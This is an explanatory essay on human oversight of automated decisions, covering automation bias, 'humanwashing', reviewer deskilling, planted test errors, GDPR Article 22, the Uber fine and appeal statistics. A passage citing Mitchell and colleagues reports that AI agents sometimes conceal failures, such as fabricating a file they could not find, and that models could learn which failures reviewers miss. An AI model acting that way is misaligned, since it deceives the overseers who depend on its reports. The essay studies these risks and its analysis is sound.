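### Trusting a system too much or too little

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they ignore a tool's good advice because they have seen it err. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with an answer somebody could in principle know, such as spotting a fault from a cockpit. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned predictions, such as how well a student will do. People rely on a system more when they are under time pressure or the task is complicated,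 and less when they have to account for their decisions to others.

Police and judges show both tendencies. In London, officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, according to research that Green cites. US judges often override risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which has kept more people in jail than following the scores would have. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

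De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study of judges who received sentencing recommendations containing mistakes made by people rather than software. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low but discount those that were mistakenly too high, so their review mostly removed errors that would have hurt the defendant.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, examined this kind of selectivity in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were again no more likely to follow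 the algorithm, but they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither extra trust in the algorithm nor this selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest, that alertness may fade.

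These experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so they don't show that participants were good at rejecting bad advice from either. Participants also faced a single decision, whereas a caseworker may review hundreds under a daily target.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred other experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat the person alone, so this isn't an argument against giving people AI advice. But it does suggest that review becomes less useful as systems improve, even without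 the fall in effort that Athey and colleagues' model predicts.

In the experiments that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions. They sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In one study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes.

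### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can easily get around such a rule by adding an employee who approves everything, and the rule may not apply to courts and child welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision. Another 14 policies emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of these concern contested American risk scores, including Allegheny County's. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines precisely what that means.

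Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise. The policies can themselves do harm, because they reassure legislators and the public that a faulty system is safe to adopt. They also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who uses it.

Green cites, among other examples, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, Northpointe's score for a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court knew the score could be wrong and relied on judges' discretion to guard against this. It upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

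In Detroit, police arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have done better, but they did not choose the system. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, then told critics that the algorithm was only a second opinion.

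Wilson and colleagues call this sort of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. They object particularly to the phrase "human in the loop", which makes more sense in engineering. When a person supervises a robot remotely, the robot's sensors send the person information and the person sends instructions back. A benefits decision has no such loop, since the information comes from many places and the result goes to the claimant. Readers can't learn from the phrase what the employee can see, when the employee can step in, or whether stepping in changes anything. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask for evidence that the person affects decisions, and to suspect humanwashing if there is none.

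*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and does not measure how often vendors or agencies mislead people. It also adopts Green's view that no empirical evidence shows oversight improving decisions. That view is too strong, because Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny's hotline staff overrode many errors. Much of Green's evidence comes from attempts to predict crime or future behaviour, where a reviewer cannot look up the answer, whereas an employee checking whether a claimant submitted a doctor's note can open the file.

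Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a system in writing, with evidence that its form of human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Green doesn't propose removing reviewers and letting the algorithms run alone. Green considers it an open empirical question whether better training and design could fix human oversight, but thinks scepticism is warranted.

### The irony of automation

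In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". An organisation automates a task because a machine does it better than the operators, then asks those operators to supervise the machine. They no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice, but they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Green adds that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right can be harder than making a prediction oneself.

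*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, measured an apparent loss of skill among doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The study compared only examinations done without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain part of the fall. With the AI on, the doctors may have found as many growths as before, but they would then have depended on it.

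*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that books, buys or edits things may keep stopping to ask for permission. After many requests, people tend to approve without looking closely, a habit known as approval fatigue. An agent also produces plans, messages and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so people look for shortcuts.

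Recent research has found reviewers taking some of these shortcuts. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An employee checking one of Nevada's draft rulings would be tempted to do the same, because the draft will probably be fluent and cite the law even when its facts are wrong.

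Reviewers recover from tiredness after a break, but they lose skill over months if they stop doing the work they review. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about newcomers, who may never learn to do a task that an agent has always done for them. An office that hires caseworkers only to approve drafts could end up with nobody who has ever decided a claim alone.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop between tired reviewers and the models they review. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions to their output. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat each approval as a success, training will favour more of those summaries. The next reviewer then has even less information for judging the work. The approvals are no longer independent evidence of good work, because the model's style helped produce them. Agents also sometimes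 conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find, and a model could learn which failures people rarely notice.

Their paper supports its position with other people's findings, and some of that evidence is thin, including programmers' own accounts of boredom and a small body of early research on brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but they have not measured it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a long plan that the user has to keep track of. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show how quickly a caseworker who reviews twenty rulings a day will lose the ability to write one.

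### When reviewers caught the errors

Allegheny County's child-neglect hotline provides some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes. Its tool, introduced in August 2016, combines hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some database searches wrongly return zeros, as if a parent had no history of a certain kind. As a result, some of the scores shown to hotline staff were wrong, and the staff didn't know about the fault.

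The county disclosed the problem, which gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study real decisions made with faulty scores. They recalculated the score that staff should have seen for each call and compared it with the one displayed. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The county required that approval to dismiss any call that scored 18 or more for the risk that a child would have to leave home. Staff decisions had changed noticeably after the tool was introduced, so staff were not simply ignoring it.

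Staff had heard the caller and could also open the records that the tool was summarising. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a digest of research, links their success to this access, because they could look up a family's correct history when the tool had miscalculated it. They also had the authority to disagree with the tool, and the office already knew how to judge a call without a score.

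Most of the scores displayed in the study were equal or close to the correct ones, so it provides little evidence of how staff would handle a system that was often badly wrong. A "correct" score was the one the tool would have produced without the fault, which may not have accurately measured the danger to a child. If the tool rated poor families too high because public agencies hold more records about them, the recalculated scores would be too high as well, and staff who followed them would count as having made no mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked separately for disparities by race and income, and found that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor widened them.

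A person with the file could see an error like the Allegheny fault, but other errors leave much less evidence for a reviewer to find.

| Error | What a reviewer needs to catch it | Can one reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program misreads a date or misses a record | The original document | Yes, given time to open it |
| The law changes but the program does not, as in Australia | Knowledge of the new law and a way to choose another outcome | Only with both |
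| The program spreads a person's wages evenly over a quarter, as in Michigan | The employer's weekly records | Only by looking outside the agency's figures |
| The program wrongly predicts that a borrower will default | An outcome that has not happened yet | No; the reviewer can only make a rival guess |
| The program refuses one group too often | Totals from many cases | Rarely, as each refusal may look reasonable |

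An office can improve its reviewers' chances of catching the first three. To catch the last two, it needs to track outcomes and compare groups, which nobody can do by reviewing one file at a time.

### Keeping reviewers alert

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring, and Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved the results. Reviewers in Nevada could read the transcript and note who should win and why before opening the draft, without writing a full ruling. The office would also have a record of each reviewer's independent opinion and of how often the draft changed it.

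Making reviewers enter an answer before they can continue takes time, and those in a hurry may just guess. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence suggests that people dislike designs that make them rely on AI less. A manager who judges such a design by a staff satisfaction survey might therefore remove a feature that works.

An office can easily calculate how much time a reviewer needs. Suppose a hearing transcript has 9,000 words and an employee reads 250 words a minute, so reading it takes 36 minutes. If the employee must approve 20 rulings in a working day of seven and a half hours, each ruling gets 22.5 minutes, which is not enough to finish the transcript. Reading the whole transcript and then checking the draft for 14 minutes would take 50 minutes per ruling, or nine rulings a day. The office should use that rate when it estimates how much money the software will save.

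Managers can also track how long reviews take. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, reviewers may have stopped reading carefully. A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, though, since they may have left the file open while away from their desk.

Breaks and shorter shifts help with tiredness, but staff need practice to keep their skills. An office could rotate employees between reviewing drafts and deciding claims without AI. If staff decided one claim in ten without the software, the office would lose roughly a tenth of the time the software saves. But they could still decide claims if the office had to withdraw the software, and the office would have a steady supply of independent decisions to compare with the software's. The case for rotation is reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues propose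 it without measured results from AI agents. They add that nobody should review output they benefit from approving, and that offices should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

Override monitoring means tracking how often, when and in which cases reviewers disagree with the system. Suppose an employee overrides 6 percent of decisions in the first hour of a shift and 2 percent in the last. If the cases arrive in random order, tiredness is a more likely explanation than a change in the system's accuracy. A decline in overrides over several months is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have fixed some faults. The office would then have to recheck a random sample of accepted decisions to find out whether reviewers are missing errors.

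The office should also look at whether overrides help or hurt the people affected. The experience with American judges suggests comparing the two kinds and checking whether people with the same score fare differently by race, because a total override rate would hide both patterns.

Monitoring how often employees override a system can distort the behaviour it measures. If managers demand a 5 percent override rate, employees can meet it by rejecting the 5 percent of decisions that are easiest to argue about. Some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that no person is really deciding, which could encourage such targets. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the records amount to workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse them in performance reviews. Employees who expect their records to be used this way may try to look independent.

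### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An office can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by placing seeded test cases, which contain known errors, among real ones. The other methods don't show this directly. Mitchell and colleagues call these cases canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining for the reviewer. Airport security similarly projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

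A benefits office could start with old claims whose right answers it knows. It would plant an error in the program's draft decision, such as a statement that a claimant resigned before seeing a doctor when the file shows the doctor's visit came first, and then add the case to an ordinary reviewer's queue. Someone outside the review team would keep the list of planted errors and make sure that no altered decision reaches a claimant.

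Suppose the office plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 20. Their observed catch rate is 40 percent, but another 50 cases might have given a somewhat different result. If p is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors and z is 1.96, a standard formula for the range of plausible true rates is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 50, this gives (0.438 ± 0.141) / 1.077, or about 28 to 54 percent. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

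If an office's program gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, the range means that reviewers probably leave between about 230 and 360 of those errors in place. This estimate is imprecise but enough to reject a claim that human review catches nearly everything. If the office planted 500 errors and reviewers caught 200, the range for the share caught would narrow to between 36 and 44 percent.

Fifty cases are too few to judge individual employees or to detect a moderate improvement. If ten employees each receive five of the cases and one employee catches two, that person's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 77 percent, so a manager has no basis for discipline. Suppose the office then trains its reviewers and they catch 27 of the next 50. The rise from 40 to 54 percent could easily be due to chance.

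The catch rate alone does not show how well reviewers judge decisions, because an employee who rejected every decision would catch all 50 errors but also reject many correct decisions. The office should therefore include cases in which it knows the program is right, and count how often reviewers reject those.

Planted errors must resemble real ones, or the results will be misleading. A misspelled name is easier to notice than a missing medical report, so a test full of misspelled names would make the reviewers look better than they are. Frequent planted errors can also keep people unusually alert. If real mistakes occur in 1 percent of cases and the office raises this to 10 percent during a test week, the result may not apply to an ordinary week. Spreading a few planted cases over the whole year avoids this, though it takes longer to collect enough of them.

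An office that plants errors to test its reviewers can plant only the kinds it has thought of. Australia's employment department would have been unlikely to test whether staff noticed that cancellation had become optional, because the department itself had misread the amendment.

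## Notice, reasons and appeal for the person affected

People affected by a decision often know of errors that no office would think to plant as a test. An appeal brings this independent evidence to someone who can act on it.

To successfully challenge an automated decision, a person has to find out that software played a part, obtain the reasons, gather evidence against them, and reach someone with the power to change the result.

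### Where people drop out

A job applicant cannot tell from a rejection email whether a recruiter opened the application. Even people who suspect that software was involved may not know what they can ask for. Research by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by the online advertising trade publication PPC Land, found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

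Some people give up on appealing because the reasons they receive are too vague. A letter may give only a category, such as "insufficient credit score", which doesn't tell the applicant which fact to dispute. The applicant can ask for more detail, but a 30-day deadline for appeals can pass before the answer arrives. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation has a month to answer a request for personal data and can extend this by two more months.

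Someone else often holds the evidence a person needs for an appeal, as employers did with the pay records in Michigan. If a company's software flags a taxi driver for a possible needless detour, the driver may need the trip's location data to contest the accusation, but that data belongs to the company.

Someone who phones about an automated decision may reach a person who can read the result on a screen but not change it. Some people give up at this point because they have found another job or borrowed money, and others because they are too ill to continue.

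These losses multiply. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 60 percent of those remaining get through each of the four steps. About 130 people complete all four (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If 80 percent of them win, the office corrects about 104 of its 1,000 mistakes.

### Article 22

European law has dealt with this problem the longest. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require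 it to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, and a German case showed how two companies could both fall outside the rule. SCHUFA, Germany's biggest credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The bureau described its method in general terms but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

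In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applicants with poor scores. The judges therefore looked at who decided on the loan in practice, whatever the lender's formal role. They also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so a regulator can enforce it for everyone, including people who don't know about it.

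The ruling left national courts to decide how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Proving that reliance takes evidence about the lender's other decisions, which a refused applicant won't have. Enforcement has also been slow. PPC Land notes that in November 2025, almost two years after the judgment, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

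### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on giving reasons began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that ran the check, resisted explaining the result. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data.

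A company may be able to explain an automated decision by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that they would have got the contract if they had lived at the same address for three years instead of one. Handing over the formula would not be enough, because few people could use it. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant can see.

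An explanation of this kind helps people correct wrong data much more than it helps them challenge an unfair rule. Someone who has in fact lived at one address for three years can use it to prove the mistake, but a person whose data is correct learns only the rule, and would need to know how it affects other people to show that it is unfair. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a 31-page draft about general and individual explanations and the limits of trade secrecy, according to PPC Land.

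Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to reasons to decisions in which a human also took part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer therefore could not refuse a request just because a caseworker had signed the decision. But Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a new decision. It also covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list, and the main rules for those systems do not start until December 2027.

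### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed it in 2020 with the French privacy regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026.

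Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, explains that Uber's software suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch authority found that low customer ratings also led to automatic suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, so many would have struggled even to start an appeal.

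The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives the period involved as 2020 to 2022, but the official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives 2018 to 2022. The Board brings together the EU's privacy regulators. According to its summary, Uber has stopped the violations.

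Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently removed a driver for fraud without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals. It said its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. Uber also says it gave up the practices in question years ago (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026).

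The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone at Uber looked at a low-rated driver's case before the account closed for good. Uber also argues that few people were affected, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for removal, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total. It set the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, which was €44.5 billion in 2025.

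By October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. Any driver the software removed in 2018 has waited eight years for a regulator to confirm that the removal was unlawful, and a fine does not compensate drivers for lost income. Reuters reported that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Its earlier work got the drivers past the third step, since they could hardly have challenged Uber's decisions without data that Uber held.

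### Attempts to loosen the rule

While this case was under way, the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of changes to EU data laws, would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which such decisions "may" be made. The conditions were largely the old exceptions, but one was much wider, letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" (wording reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). A lender whose employees could easily assess a loan application currently has trouble arguing that automation is necessary, but under the proposal the availability of those employees would not have counted against it.

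According to PPC Land, the Uber decision would have looked different under such a law. Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers required quick suspensions for fraud, even though an employee could have ordered them. But the proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22. Drivers would have kept the right in the third paragraph to bring in a human and contest the decision, and Uber would still have had to inform them. The main change would have been that Uber could suspend a driver first and leave the driver to object afterward.

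Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were unenthusiastic. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the Council's first draft, in February, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The change partly returned in April. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but adds a clarification to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law. Under this clarification, automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Recitals don't create rules, but judges use them to interpret the articles, so companies could still gain much of what the Commission had offered them.

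Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and the proposal has already attracted more than 1,000 amendments there (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl reports that Parliament should be ready in February. Article 22 applies unchanged until the new law takes effect.

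Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 limits the general ban to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. For other important decisions, organisations can use full automation as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender that uses only ordinary financial data therefore no longer needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions. Applicants' protection now depends much more on whether they understand the notice and respond to it. The Act also lets ministers define what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

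### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and a person's rights depend on what the decision is about. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires a state to offer welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stops their payments. Later cases allow less protection for some other benefits, depending on how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and what extra safeguards would cost.

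People get less protection from decisions by private firms. A lender that refuses credit must give the main specific reasons, whether a clerk or a formula made the decision, but it doesn't have to offer an appeal. Employers generally have no federal duty to tell applicants that software rejected them. In 2025, California adopted regulations that require companies to give people notice of some automated decisions and, in certain cases, a way to opt out. Companies must comply by January 2027. A federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, would require disclosure and an opt-out for profiling used in decisions about healthcare, housing or jobs, according to PPC Land.

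American law is strongest in protecting government benefits, and that protection extends to decisions made by humans, where Article 22 of the GDPR is weakest. A welfare recipient is entitled to a hearing even if a caseworker wrote the whole decision, because due process protects people from wrongful loss of their benefits, whatever tool the agency used. A job applicant at a private company may have no right to a hearing.

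### An appeal to the same databases

Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant could complete every step and still have no effective appeal. The government introduced the grant in 2020 for unemployed adults with almost no income, and by 2025 it paid 370 rand (about $20) a month. People applied online, and the South African Social Security Agency checked their details against official databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records. It also asked banks how much money had entered applicants' accounts. If more than 624 rand had arrived in a month, the system treated the applicant as having too much income.

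A bank deposit doesn't show what the money was for. Suppose an unemployed man's sister sends him 700 rand for a bus ticket to a funeral. The bank reports the deposit accurately, but the system counts it as income and refuses him 370 rand for food. Outdated records caused a similar problem, for example when an unemployment insurance database still listed someone who had lost their job.

The man could appeal to a tribunal, but he could not submit new evidence, such as a letter from his sister. Because the tribunal had to rely on the same kind of data that had produced the refusal, it was likely to repeat the agency's mistakes.

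The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of the scheme unlawful. It objected to the online-only application process, which excluded people without internet access, and to the very broad definition of income. It also ruled that people must be able to give the tribunal new evidence.

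The government then sought permission to appeal. Under South African law, this normally suspends a court's orders until the appeal process ends. The ruling alone therefore did not require the agency to change its checks, and the man with the bus ticket would have had to keep applying under the old ones.

### How much appeals correct

The share of denials overturned on appeal is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate of appeals. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, shows how small that share can be.

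The insurer's nH Predict software estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health plan for older Americans. They claimed that about 0.2 percent of patients appealed against denials and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed, which would mean that appeals reversed only about 0.18 percent of all denials.

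UnitedHealth replied that the lawsuit had no merit. It said nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It said the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He also excused the families from first completing Medicare's appeals process. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

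Official figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2018 that patients and providers appealed 1 percent of denials between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers reversed 75 percent of the denials they appealed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, later calculated that people appealed 11.7 percent of refusals to approve treatment in advance in 2023, and that 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded.

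| Denials | Appeal rate | Success rate | Share of all denials reversed | Reversed per 10,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the families allege | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 18 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2014 to 2016 | 1% | 75% | 0.75% | 75 |
| Medicare Advantage, advance approvals, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% | 956 |

The success rates in the table are fairly similar, but the share of all denials reversed on appeal is over fifty times as large in the last row as in the first. An agency that wants to correct more mistakes may therefore gain more from making it easier to appeal, through a clearer letter or a longer deadline, than from better tribunals.

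The families' figures don't establish their claim that nH Predict had a 90 percent error rate. Of every 10,000 denials, 20 went to appeal and 18 of those, or 90 percent, were reversed. The total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 9,998, if they were all wrong.

Let e be the share of all denials that are wrong, w the share of wrongly denied people who appeal, and r the share of correctly denied people who do. If the appeal body always decides correctly, the success rate is

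ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

The success rate of appeals equals the error rate e only if w and r are the same, meaning that people with good cases are as likely to appeal as anyone else. Usually they are more likely to appeal, because they have a doctor's support or know that a date is wrong, so the success rate overstates the error rate. It can also understate the error rate if the people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal.

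In another report, from 2022, the inspector general examined a random sample of 250 refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers to approve treatment in advance, and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Under the formula, wrongly denied people would have to be about 30 times as likely to appeal as others to turn a 13 percent error rate into KFF's 81.7 percent success rate. The sample dates from 2019 and KFF's figure from 2023, so the comparison is rough. Insurers probably also reversed some denials because the patient's doctor sent in a missing document, and those denials may have been right on the evidence available at the time.

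In Michigan, by contrast, the two rates happened to match, but nobody could have known this from the appeals alone. A very high success rate on appeal is a good reason to reopen a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed, but it can't replace that sample.

### Who carries the burden

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who study technology law, argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people needed. Most people have too little time, money and expertise to use such rights. The problem is especially serious for benefits, where the people hurt most by a wrong refusal are often the least able to fight it. An applicant for South Africa's grant may have to choose between buying food and buying the mobile data needed to appeal. Individual rights can also let an agency blame people for not appealing, as if they had accepted the decision.

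Defenders of these rights can point to what a few determined people have uncovered. Complaints from 171 drivers led to the finding against Uber, and the dispute over the €10 phone contract led to a ruling for the whole EU. In Idaho, a few disabled adults sued after the state cut their care budgets, and their lawsuit revealed that the state's formula rested on faulty data. A federal judge found in 2016 that the process violated the due process rights of about 4,000 people. A regulator might never have examined any of these systems if nobody had known that a particular decision was wrong.

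Nearly all of these people had help, though. A human rights group filed the French drivers' complaint, and the American Civil Liberties Union represented the Idaho claimants. The GDPR allows non-profit organisations to complain on people's behalf. This answers part of the criticism, because a driver who joins a collective complaint doesn't have to understand Article 22. But somebody still has to fund the organisation, and it will take only a few of the cases it is offered.

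An institution can also settle with the complainant before anyone learns anything from the case. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged a debt that Australia's Robodebt scheme had calculated from averaged income. The government recalculated the debt and told her she owed nothing, so the court never ruled on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, supported by the same legal aid organisation, obtained a court order in November 2019 that her debt had no proper basis. The government later refunded hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had never gone to court.

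The refunds reached those people because the government searched for other debts calculated in the same way. An agency could do this whenever an appeal succeeds because of a faulty rule or data source, without waiting for a second claimant to appeal. In the South African example, if the appeal over the bus ticket succeeded, the agency would look for everyone it had refused because of a one-off deposit, and the man's sister would have to write only one letter.

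## Records, public registers and audits

South Africa's benefits agency could not find everyone it had refused over a one-off deposit if it kept only its refusal letters. It would need records of what each applicant's bank had reported and which income rule the program had applied that month.

### What to store for each decision

Suppose one of Nevada's AI-drafted rulings goes against a claimant, and a court takes up the case two years later. By then the legal database has changed, Google has replaced the model, and the employee who approved the draft works elsewhere. To reconstruct how the state reached the ruling, the court needs five kinds of record.

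| Record | What it should include | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The form, the hearing transcript and every document the software retrieved, as they stood that day, including blank fields | Whether the doctor's note was missing or the software ignored it |
| System version | The model or code, its instructions, any cut-off scores, and the version of the legal database | Whether the same fault affected other claims |
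| Output | The draft or score before anyone edited it | Whether the error came from the software or the employee |
| Reviewer's action | Which documents the employee opened, for how long, and what the employee changed | Whether a person decided anything |
| Reasons | The facts and the rule behind the final ruling | What the claimant has to disprove on appeal |

The inputs to a decision are easy to lose because a database may overwrite old values. If an employer corrects a wage report in April, a rerun of the March decision will use the corrected wages and hide the mistake. In Allegheny County, researchers could tell which child-neglect scores had been wrong only because they could recalculate the score that staff should have seen for each call.

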